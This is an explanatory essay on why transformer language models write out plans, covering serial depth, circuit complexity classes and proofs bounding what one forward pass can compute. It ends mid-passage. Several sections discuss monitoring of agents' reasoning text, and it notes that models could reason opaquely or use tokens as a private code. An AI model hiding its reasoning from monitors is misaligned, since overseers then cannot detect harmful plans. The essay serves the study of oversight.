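# Why language models plan in text: the limits on sequential computation in transformers

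## How a transformer produces text, and the claim to be tested

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out a plan before they carry out a task. A model that has to repair a program may begin by writing several paragraphs about what could be wrong, which file to open first and what to do if the first repair fails. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and some researchers think this design explains the written plans. A transformer does an enormous amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, but only a limited number of steps one after another. These researchers argue that a plan takes more steps than that.

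### From text to the next token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most language models now use only the half of it that generates text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The 2017 English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model).

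The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 96, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes each token's vector as a running total, called the "residual stream". Each layer takes in the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

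Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward part works on every position in the text separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. For the token at position $t$ it computes a query vector $q_t$, and for that position and every earlier one, $j$, a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result:

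$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In "she shut the drawer and locked it", attention at "it" can bring in information from "drawer". A layer runs several of these operations in parallel. A mask blocks every position after $t$, so no token can draw on later text.

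After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run from the first layer to the final one is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

The next pass reuses work from earlier passes. Because of the mask, a new token cannot change anything the network computed at earlier positions, so the software can keep the keys and values from every layer at those positions and compute only the new position. These stored keys and values hold more information than the words themselves. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) points out that when the next token is easy to predict, training favours using the spare computation to produce results that will be useful later in the text.

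### Which way information can move

The explanation depends on one restriction on how the stored results can be used. The table below illustrates it with a three-layer transformer that has received two tokens from a user and produced a third. The layers run from bottom to top, and each cell lists what that layer draws on.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | layer 2 at position 1 | layer 2 at positions 1 and 2 | layer 2 at positions 1 to 3 |
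| Layer 2 | layer 1 at position 1 | layer 1 at positions 1 and 2 | layer 1 at positions 1 to 3 |
| Layer 1 | token 1 | tokens 1 and 2 | tokens 1 to 3 |
| Token | from the user | from the user | chosen from the output of layer 3 at position 2 |

Each step inside the network goes up one layer and may also move to a later position. A chain of dependent steps therefore ends after three layers, however long the text is. Information can return to the bottom only through the token in the last column, which is determined by the top layer at position 2 and then enters at layer 1. In a 96-layer model, a result computed at layer 60 for one word can reach layers 61 to 96 at later words, but it can reach layers 1 to 60 only if the model outputs it as text.

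A token chosen from a vocabulary of 37,000 carries at most about 15 bits to later steps, while the vector used to choose it holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. A model can pass on more information through text only by writing many tokens.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, measured the effect of this restriction on a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid, and the network must work out the agent's final position from its starting position and 100 random actions (step forward, turn left, turn right). A person could do this easily by noting down the current square and direction and updating the note after each action. A transformer can keep such a note in its activations, but each update moves the note up a layer, and the transformer runs out of layers before it has processed all the actions. It could instead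 process all the actions at once, but this is hard because the effect of each action depends on the direction the agent is facing by then. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a modified version in which every layer could use a blend of all layers' outputs at earlier positions reached 100%.

The second task was to follow short programs with three variables. The standard model scored 33.7% with four layers and only 47.4% with eight, while the modified model scored 99.1%. These were small networks trained for the experiment, so the results illustrate the mechanism well but give little idea of where the limit lies in a large model.

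The restriction comes from a design that makes training faster. Recurrent networks, the leading design before 2017, carry a state from each word to the next, so the thousandth state can't be computed until the 999 before it have been. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to avoid this delay. By their count, the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer. Graphics processors can therefore work on all positions of a training text at the same time.

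All this applies to the standard transformer, but developers have begun to depart from that design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) discusses a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which means running some layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra's depth is still limited, though the limit may be higher than GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) notes that the longest computation between readable tokens is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer, but could be far longer in a network that feeds its activations back to itself throughout a text.

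### Total computation and serial depth

A very large network can still have too few sequential steps to solve a problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing many easy Sudoku grids with one hard grid. In the easy grids, many blanks can be filled independently, so a roomful of people would finish them quickly. In the hard grid, each blank depends on others, so extra people would mostly have to wait. The two jobs may take the same total effort but differ in serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps where each step depends on the one before.

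Wider vectors and longer prompts increase a transformer's total computation but don't add layers. Adding layers does increase depth, but the number of layers is fixed before training starts, while a problem can be any length. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the architecture, a single pass through the network with fixed depth, from the running model, which takes its own output as input and can keep computing for as long as it writes.

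### Chain of thought, reasoning models and planning

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model generates and then uses as input before it gives its answer. In the grid problem, a model could write the agent's square and direction after every action. Each pass would then have to work out only one action, because the result of the previous action re-enters at the first layer as text.

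Any capable language model will produce a chain of thought if a user asks for one. A reasoning model produces one because its developer trained it to reason at length before acting or answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a reward. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so the text before it can take any form that helps the model reach that answer.

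Planning means choosing what to do by working out what sequences of actions would lead to. Suppose a model has to free space on a server. It works out that deleting a folder of logs would make a billing program fail, so it compresses the folder instead. The model has planned, whether or not it wrote any of this reasoning down. A model can also write a list of steps under the heading "Plan" without planning, because its training text contains many such lists and it can reproduce their form without working out any consequences.

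Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, seem to do much of their planning in text. Overseers already depend on this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which a second model reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them.

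### The architecture explanation

The architecture explanation holds that models plan in generated text because one forward pass allows too few sequential steps for the computation a plan requires. Its main source is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper examines whether reading a model's chain of thought could reveal an intention to cause harm. It argues that the most serious harms would probably require sophisticated planning, and that planning requires working memory to store intermediate results for further reasoning. The stored keys and values are also a memory, but their contents can only move upward through the layers, so they cannot support a long series of revisions. A transformer therefore has to use its chain of thought for any long enough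 series of sequential steps.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in writing. The first is necessity, where the model fails at a task unless it writes. The second is propensity, where the model could succeed without writing but tends to write anyway. Only necessity supports the architecture explanation, but the text looks the same in both cases. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the revealing text in published examples comes from each. To separate them, an experimenter has to remove the text and see whether the model still succeeds.

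*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), a talk based on the paper, claims that agents will need to write out their plans in order to complete them, and will also tend to do so. The need applies to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, which the talk defines as those a model could not complete without a chain of thought. This definition makes the need true of any such task, but doesn't identify which tasks those are. The substantive question is whether they include the kind of planning models actually do. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that they do, at least in part, using results from complexity theory to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

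Laid out in full, the explanation has five premises.

1. One forward pass is shallow. It runs a fixed number of layers in order, and a longer prompt adds none.
2. Planning needs more depth than one pass has. This is a claim about planning itself, and it fails wherever there is a shortcut, for instance when the model has seen the same plan in training or can weigh all the options side by side.
3. Generated tokens supply the missing depth. Each one returns a result to the first layer, so a model that writes a thousand tokens can go through its layers a thousand times in sequence.
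4. The limit binds in real models. Ninety-six layers is a limit, but the tasks people set may fall well short of it, and a model may have learned to use its layers very efficiently.
5. The tokens carry the plan in words. A transformer's wiring forces long computations through tokens, but it does not force the tokens to mean what they mean in English. Korbak and colleagues attribute their ordinary meaning to pretraining on human text, and they accept that a model could in principle use them as a private code.

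On a rival view, the same behaviour is evidence that any agent must form explicit plans to pursue distant goals competently, and language models write plans because they are becoming such agents. If so, a network with ample serial depth would still form explicit plans in some form. The architecture explanation gives no reason to expect this.

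## What makes a problem inherently sequential

The architecture explanation holds only if even the best method of planning takes many sequential steps. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, measures sequential steps with circuits.

### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes bits (zeros and ones) as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit's size as the number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

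Depth measures the time a computation takes with as many workers as it can use. If each gate has a worker who starts as soon as the bits from the gates below arrive, gates that depend only on the input finish in the first round, gates that depend on those finish in the second, and the number of rounds needed for the output equals the circuit's depth. For example, checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven two-input AND gates. The depth is seven if the gates form a chain, each passing its result to the next, but only three if they combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one bit is left. The depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest circuit that solves it, which people may not have found yet.

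A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. Theorists study how the size and depth of these circuits grow with $n$. Without a limit on size, depth would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a very shallow circuit can answer any yes-or-no question by comparing the input with a list of every input whose answer is yes. For 1,000-bit inputs, that list could have up to $2^{1000}$ entries, a 302-digit number. Theorists therefore usually require size to be polynomial, meaning at most about $n^k$ for some fixed $k$.

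### Pairing off neighbours

A person with a calculator adds 1,000 numbers in 999 steps, one after another. A team of 500 could add neighbouring pairs at the same time, which leaves 500 sums. The next rounds leave 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The team still does 999 additions but finishes in ten rounds. Each extra round doubles how many numbers can be added, so a large enough team could add a million numbers in 20 rounds. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up.

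The same method works for shuffles. Suppose five cards go through a list of 1,000 shuffles, each of which moves the cards between five places in some fixed way, and we want to know where each card ends up. A dealer would carry out the shuffles in order, but a worker can merge shuffles 501 and 502 without knowing where the cards are at that point. If shuffle 501 moves the card in place 1 to place 4, and shuffle 502 moves the card in place 4 to place 2, the merged shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 2. A merged shuffle is still one of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, so it is as easy to write down and apply as the originals. Ten rounds of merging reduce the list to one shuffle.

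Fan and colleagues' grid task also has this shortcut. A worker can tabulate the result of two actions for every possible starting square and direction. Workers can then merge these tables in pairs until one table covers all 100 actions, which takes seven rounds in total. A task can therefore need far fewer sequential steps than the obvious method, although the standard transformer in that experiment evidently did not learn to use the shortcut reliably.

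### The classes from AC0 to P

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that solve them. The table lists six, from the smallest class to the largest.

| Class | What solves its problems | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Adding $n$ numbers |
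| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Composing $n$ shuffles of five objects |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as the logarithm of $n$ | Following a chain of pointers |
| NL | The same computer with the ability to guess | Finding whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| P | A computer that runs for polynomial time | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

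Constant-depth circuits can solve some problems that people solve step by step, such as adding two long numbers. People adding by hand pass carries from right to left, one column at a time. But in binary, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column between them contains at least one 1. An AC0 circuit can check this for all columns at once.

Majority gates let a circuit count, which adding many numbers requires. Circuits with these gates can add 1,000 numbers or a million at the same fixed depth, so addition doesn't need even the ten rounds of pairing. In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, so the output can depend on all $n$ bits only if the depth is at least logarithmic in $n$.

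L and NL limit memory instead of depth. Suppose each entry in a list of 1,000 names another, and we want to know whether the chain that starts at entry A ever reaches entry B. A computer can follow the chain while storing little more than its current position and a step count, at about ten bits each. The problem also has a fast parallel solution, although it looks sequential. The parallel method first makes B point to itself. In each round, it then updates all the entries at once, replacing each entry's pointer with the pointer of the entry it points to. The pointers reach two steps ahead after the first round, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth, by which time A's pointer leads to B if the chain ever gets there.

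In a map of one-way streets, a junction can have several exits. A computer that always guessed the right exit could find a route while remembering only its current junction. NL contains the problems that such a machine can solve, where the answer is yes if at least one series of guesses leads to a yes. The parallel method is again doubling. Workers record which pairs of junctions have a route of at most two streets, then four, then eight. For 1,000 junctions this takes ten rounds, and each round is about ten two-input gates deep, so the total depth grows as $(\log n)^2$.

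One more class marks out everything with a fast parallel method in this sense. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, define NC as the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a depth of at most some fixed power of $\log n$. The classes nest as follows, provided that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths:

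$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{NL} \subseteq \mathrm{NC} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Only the first step in this chain has been proved strict, because the majority function is in TC0 but not in AC0. Most complexity theorists believe that the other classes differ too, but nobody has proved it for any neighbouring pair. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody knew even whether TC0 equals P, the two ends of the remaining chain.

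### Steps that do not merge

In repeated squaring, a computer squares a number, divides by a fixed modulus, keeps the remainder, and then does the same to that remainder. With modulus 77 and starting number 3, the results are 9, then 4 (because $81 = 77 + 4$), then 16, 25 and 9 again.

Two squarings merge into "raise to the fourth power", but the merged step takes as much work as the two it replaces. Merging 500 squarings gives "raise to the power $2^{500}$", and the only known general way to do that is to square 500 times. The method from the grid task, a table of results for every possible starting number, is easy with modulus 77 but impractical with a modulus of 600 digits. Pairing works for shuffles of five cards because each step passes on only one of 120 possible arrangements. It works for sums because "add 5" and "add 7" merge into "add 12", which is no harder to apply than either.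 A long sequence of steps is hard to shorten by pairing when each step passes on a large amount of information and the steps have no structure that keeps merged steps easy to apply.

Repeated squaring does have a shortcut for anyone who can factor the modulus. Since $77 = 7 \times 11$, the exponent matters only up to its remainder after division by $6 \times 10 = 60$. After 1,000 squarings the exponent is $2^{1000}$, which leaves remainder 16, and so

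$$3^{2^{1000}} \equiv 3^{16} \equiv 25 \pmod{77}$$

If you square 3 repeatedly and keep only the remainder after dividing by 35, the remainders alternate between 11 and 16 from the second squaring on, so four squarings give the same result as a thousand. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for when the divisor is the product of two very large unknown primes. Cryptographers have used this to design time-lock puzzles, which are meant to take a set amount of time to open however many computers the solver owns, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and the evidence consists mostly of failed attempts to find one.

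There is stronger support for the claim that circuit evaluation is inherently sequential. The problem is to work out a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and input bits. Workers can do this in a number of rounds equal to the circuit's depth, but a circuit with 1,000 gates may be nearly 1,000 gates deep. If 300 wires carry bits from the first half of the circuit to the second, a table of the second half's output for every combination of those bits would need $2^{300}$ entries, which is too many to compute in advance.

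Every problem in P can be reduced to evaluating a circuit. A program that runs in polynomial time can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size, in which each group of gates does the work of one step of the program. Li and colleagues cite a 1979 result that $T$ steps need only about $T \log T$ gates. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Problems in P with this property are called P-complete, and textbooks call them inherently sequential, on the assumption that NC and P differ.

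### Outside TC0 and still fast in parallel

Problems that seem to lie outside TC0 differ greatly in how many sequential rounds the known methods take. A thousand shuffles can be composed in ten parallel rounds, while evaluating a circuit of a thousand gates may take nearly a thousand. Accounts of what transformers can do often call all such problems inherently sequential. Li and colleagues, for example, trained small transformers on shuffle composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, and describe all three as conjectured to require inherently serial computation. That description is fair if it means only that constant depth is not enough.

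The reason for placing shuffles outside TC0 is a theorem David Barrington published in 1989. He proved that composing shuffles of five cards is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 translates into it. His construction turns each gate of a circuit into a sequence of shuffles that leaves the cards where they are if the gate outputs 0 and applies a five-cycle if it outputs 1. A five-cycle is a shuffle that would take each card through all five places if repeated.

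For an AND gate, let $A$ and $B$ be the combined shuffles for its two inputs, and carry out

$$A,\; B,\; A^{-1},\; B^{-1}$$

where $A^{-1}$ undoes $A$. If the first input is 0, then $A$ does nothing and $B^{-1}$ undoes $B$, so the cards end where they started. The same happens if the second input is 0. If both are 1, the shuffles do not cancel, because the order of shuffles matters, and with a suitable choice of five-cycles the result is again a five-cycle. A NOT gate needs only a small change to the sequence, and OR gates can be built from AND and NOT.

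Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes at most $4^{10}$ shuffles, or about a million. A circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes at most $n^2$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$. So constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compose shuffles of five objects only if they can solve everything in NC1. The construction needs at least five objects, and composing shuffles of four or fewer is in TC0.

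A problem that needs logarithmic depth eventually outgrows any network with a fixed number of layers, but doubling the length of the input adds only one round of computation. If each round took a few layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for a very long list of shuffles. If the required depth instead grew in proportion to the length of the input, a much shorter input would need more than 96 layers. The fixed number of layers is therefore a much stronger explanation of why models plan in text if planning resembles circuit evaluation than if it resembles shuffling cards.

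### What the hardness claims rest on

The claim that composing shuffles requires more than constant depth depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, and the claim that P-complete problems are inherently sequential depends on NC ≠ P. Neither conjecture has been proved. If TC0 equaled P, constant-depth circuits could solve every problem in P, and the theoretical case for a limit on what shallow networks can do would largely disappear.

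The main evidence for NC ≠ P is that nobody has found a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem in half a century, even though a method for one would work for all of them. Proving the conjecture is hard because a proof has to rule out every possible circuit, including kinds that nobody has thought of. For TC0 ≠ NC1, the known results are surprisingly close to what a proof would need. Any circuit of $d$ layers of counting gates that decides whether a string of $n$ bits has an odd number of 1s needs slightly more than $n$ wires, roughly $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ with $c$ about 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate the two classes if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every $c$ above 1.

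These two conjectures appear to have remained open in early December 2026, although AI systems settled many other open problems in complexity theory that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the manuscripts brought the P versus NP problem closer to a solution. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find.) One of the new theorems concerns L, a class in the table. It shows that a computer with logarithmic memory gains no power from making random choices (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), but it does not settle whether L differs from NC1 or from P.

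In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries. The corresponding result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates would be that some problems of counting solutions can't be solved by polynomial-size circuits of depth $(\log n)^2$. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the new theorem does not imply this, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. Counting problems are at least as hard as anything in P, so a proof that some problem in P can't be solved by any circuits of NC's size and depth would also give the missing result.

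OpenAI also found the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, $9/4$, and proved that no method can beat it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The bound limits the total number of operations but implies little about depth, because each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum of products, and shallow circuits can compute all the entries at once.

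Results from the same months gave some reason to doubt conjectures about hardness. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c > 0$. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

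The refutation gives only limited reason to doubt NC ≠ P, because the hypothesis set a precise rate of growth and the new algorithm beats it only slightly. Refuting NC ≠ P would require compressing every polynomial-time computation into a number of rounds that grows only as a power of $\log n$. The assumption that repeated squaring is inherently sequential is less secure, since a fast way to factor large numbers would provide a shortcut for long runs of it. In late November, Aaronson was virtually certain that AI labs held unpublished results that would break cryptosystems now in use, though he was much less sure what those results were.

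Experts also disagree about how soon the major conjectures will be proved. Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines, because he knew of no good approach (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

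## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Theorists study what a single forward pass can compute by translating the network into a circuit. If circuits of some class can reproduce the network for any choice of weights, the network cannot solve problems outside that class. Which class is sufficient depends on how attention works and how precisely the network stores numbers. Theorists first analyzed a simplified form of attention, which made transformers look weaker than they are.

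### Hard attention

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, using two test problems. The first, parity, is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. The same problem arises in language with repeated negation. A sentence like "it is not the case that it is not the case that it rained" amounts to "it rained" only if the number of negations is even. The second problem is to check that brackets of two types nest correctly, as in "([])" but not "([)]". This is a simple model of how clauses sit inside other clauses.

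Hahn's strongest results are for hard attention, where each head (one of the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel) takes information only from the position with the highest score. To show that such a network cannot compute parity on long strings, Hahn fixes some of the input symbols to control where the heads attend. If a head gives its highest score to a 1 at position 7, he puts a 1 there, and the head then attends to that position whatever the other symbols are. He repeats this layer by layer. However many layers the network has, he can leave 90% of the symbols free and still make the output depend on at most $c$ of them, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, at least one free bit therefore has no effect on the output, so flipping it changes the parity without changing the network's answer.

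The method works only on problems where no small set of symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention network can check whether a string is all 1s, because one head can attend to a 0 if there is one.

Language models in practice use softmax attention, which mixes information from all positions. Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. As the text gets longer, each symbol's share of the mixture can shrink, so flipping one bit changes the output less, and the network's confidence in its answer approaches 50%. The network can still answer correctly even when its confidence is only slightly above 50%. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector, can bring its confidence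 arbitrarily close to certainty.

A transformer can compute parity in a single pass because parity depends only on the number of 1s. An attention head that weights all $n$ bits equally computes their average, and multiplying that average by $n$ gives the number of 1s.

### The TC0 bound

Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey reports that hard-attention networks are confined to AC0 however precise their numbers are. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) studies a more realistic form of attention, in which a head may spread its attention evenly over several positions. Transformers with this form of attention exceed the limits of hard attention, but the paper proves that they stay within TC0 if they store values as floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions.

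*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) extends the bound to any way of scoring positions, including softmax. It assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the network's values have at most $c \log n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens, where $c$ is a constant. That is enough to refer to positions in the text, since numbering the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 can read takes 11 bits, but far too little to store the whole text at one position.

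The proof builds the circuit mostly from lookup tables. A function whose input has $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit can therefore use one AND gate to recognise each possible input and one OR gate to compute each bit of the output. With NOT gates at the bottom, this takes depth three and polynomial size. If $n$ is 1,024 and $c$ is 2, for example, the table has about a million rows. A table can represent any such function, so the proof works whatever the network has learned.

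This scheme doesn't work for the sums in attention, which run over all $n$ positions, because a table for them would have exponentially many rows. Circuits with majority gates can instead add any number of terms without getting deeper. If $d_\oplus$ is the depth of such a circuit, one layer needs the following depth.

| Step | What the circuit computes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How well each position matches each other position | 3 |
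| First sum | The total of the scores, for each position | $d_\oplus$ |
| Weighting | Each score divided by the total and multiplied by the vector it applies to | 3 |
| Second sum | The total of the weighted vectors | $d_\oplus$ |
| Feed-forward part | The layer's output, from the heads' results and the previous vector | 3 |

Each step runs for all positions at once, so a layer has depth $9 + 2d_\oplus$. The embedding of the tokens adds 3 at the start, and a transformer with $\ell$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

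$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,\ell$$

For 96 layers, the circuit's depth is $867 + 192\,d_\oplus$, which does not depend on the length of the text. Going from a ten-token prompt to a million-token prompt makes the circuit much larger but no deeper, and this constant depth puts the transformer in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any length of text. Without such a program, a family of circuits could have a different answer wired in for each length, and some such families solve problems that no computer can. This result lets them compare transformers directly with L and P. For instance, any problem a transformer can solve perfectly in one pass is no harder than deciding whether two points in a network of two-way streets are connected.

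If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer cannot solve some problems in a single pass. If TC0 differs from NC1, it cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of shuffles of five objects. If TC0 differs from P, it cannot solve systems of linear equations in general or evaluate arbitrary circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal also include a formal version of planning among these problems. These results concern exact solutions for inputs of every length, and they note that a transformer may solve short instances easily.

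### What remains possible

TC0 still contains many problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit if the prompt contains a description of the circuit. Li and colleagues show that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the text, so the upper bound can't be lowered for transformers that wide.

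*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) overstates these limits when it gives multi-digit addition as an example of what a transformer of finite depth and precision cannot compute in one pass. Addition is in AC0, so a limit on depth does not rule it out. The survey also cites experiments in which trained transformers made mistakes with carries, but those mistakes need another explanation. For example, the models may have learned a method that works only for the lengths and digit patterns in their training data. A model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that the task requires more depth than the model has.

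### Numbers that stop counting

Real transformers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the text is. Li and colleagues prove that this lowers the bound from TC0 to AC0, because a network that rounds after every addition eventually loses the ability to count.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds up a long row of 1s. The total is correct up to 1,000, but the next sum, 1,001, rounds back to 1,000, so the total stays there. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, this happens at 2,048.

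The proof treats the running total as a machine with a fixed number of states, one for each number the format can represent. Rounded addition preserves order, so adding the same number to two totals never makes the smaller one exceed the larger. The machine therefore can't cycle through its states the way a parity checker flips between "even" and "odd" at every 1. An older theorem shows that AC0 circuits can simulate any machine that never cycles in this way.

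This rules out parity on sufficiently long strings without relying on any conjecture, since theorists have proved that parity lies outside AC0. The result doesn't contradict Chiang and Cholak's transformer, which needs more precise numbers as strings get longer. It depends on adding the terms one after another, and Li and colleagues left open what happens if the computer adds them in pairs, as in a tree.

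They also point out a gap in the earlier TC0 proofs, which assume that the network computes each long sum exactly and rounds only at the end. If the network instead rounds after every addition, they could prove the TC0 bound for logarithmic precision only for fixed-point numbers, where the decimal point stays in one place. They left the question open for floating-point numbers of growing precision. The gap matters little for the architecture explanation, because real models have fixed precision and the AC0 bound covers them.

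### Dropping the assumptions

If a network could store numbers with unlimited precision, attention could pack an entire text into one number, for instance by giving each token its own group of digits. The feed-forward part would then have the whole text as its input, and its lookup table would need a row for every possible text. Early proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied, according to Merrill and Sabharwal, on infinite precision and on feed-forward parts of unlimited power, neither of which any real model has.

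The theorems also depend on the assumption that texts can be arbitrarily long. If no text exceeds some maximum length, a big enough shallow circuit can list all the answers. The theorems therefore describe how the required depth grows with text length, but they don't give the number of steps at which a particular model will fail. They also assume that the network never reads its own output, so they no longer apply once a model writes intermediate text.

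The fixed number of layers is the most informative assumption to relax. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to $\log n$ can recognise every regular language. This means they can do any task that a machine with a fixed number of states could do while reading the text once from left to right. One such task is tracking five cards through a list of shuffles, which takes 120 states. These transformers can also decide whether two points in a network are connected. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for either problem.

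If such a model needs 20 layers for a thousand tokens, it needs only about 40 for a million. In the paper's experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the theory. This supports the view that a deep model can follow a long series of changes to a small state without writing anything down.

Logarithmic depth helps much less with circuit evaluation, which is P-complete. Setting $\ell = \log n$ in Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives a circuit whose depth also grows as $\log n$, which is within NC. Unless NC equals P, such a transformer still can't solve any P-complete problem.

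### A bound that needs no conjecture

Most of the limits above rest on unproved conjectures. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on chained lookups without relying on any. Their proof covers decoders, the masked transformers that generate text, with any fixed number of layers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had earlier proved such a limit for a single layer and two lookups, such as finding Ana's mother in one list and the mother's birthplace in another. In that proof, the heads can't carry enough information about the second list to answer for every person who might be the mother.

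Chen and colleagues' task is a longer chain of lookups. Suppose a prompt contains three tables followed by a question. One table lists each customer's branch, another lists each branch's manager on each weekday, and the third lists each manager's phone number for each type of emergency. The question names a customer, a weekday and a type of emergency, and the answer is a phone number. The tables appear in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, with the phone numbers first and the branches last.

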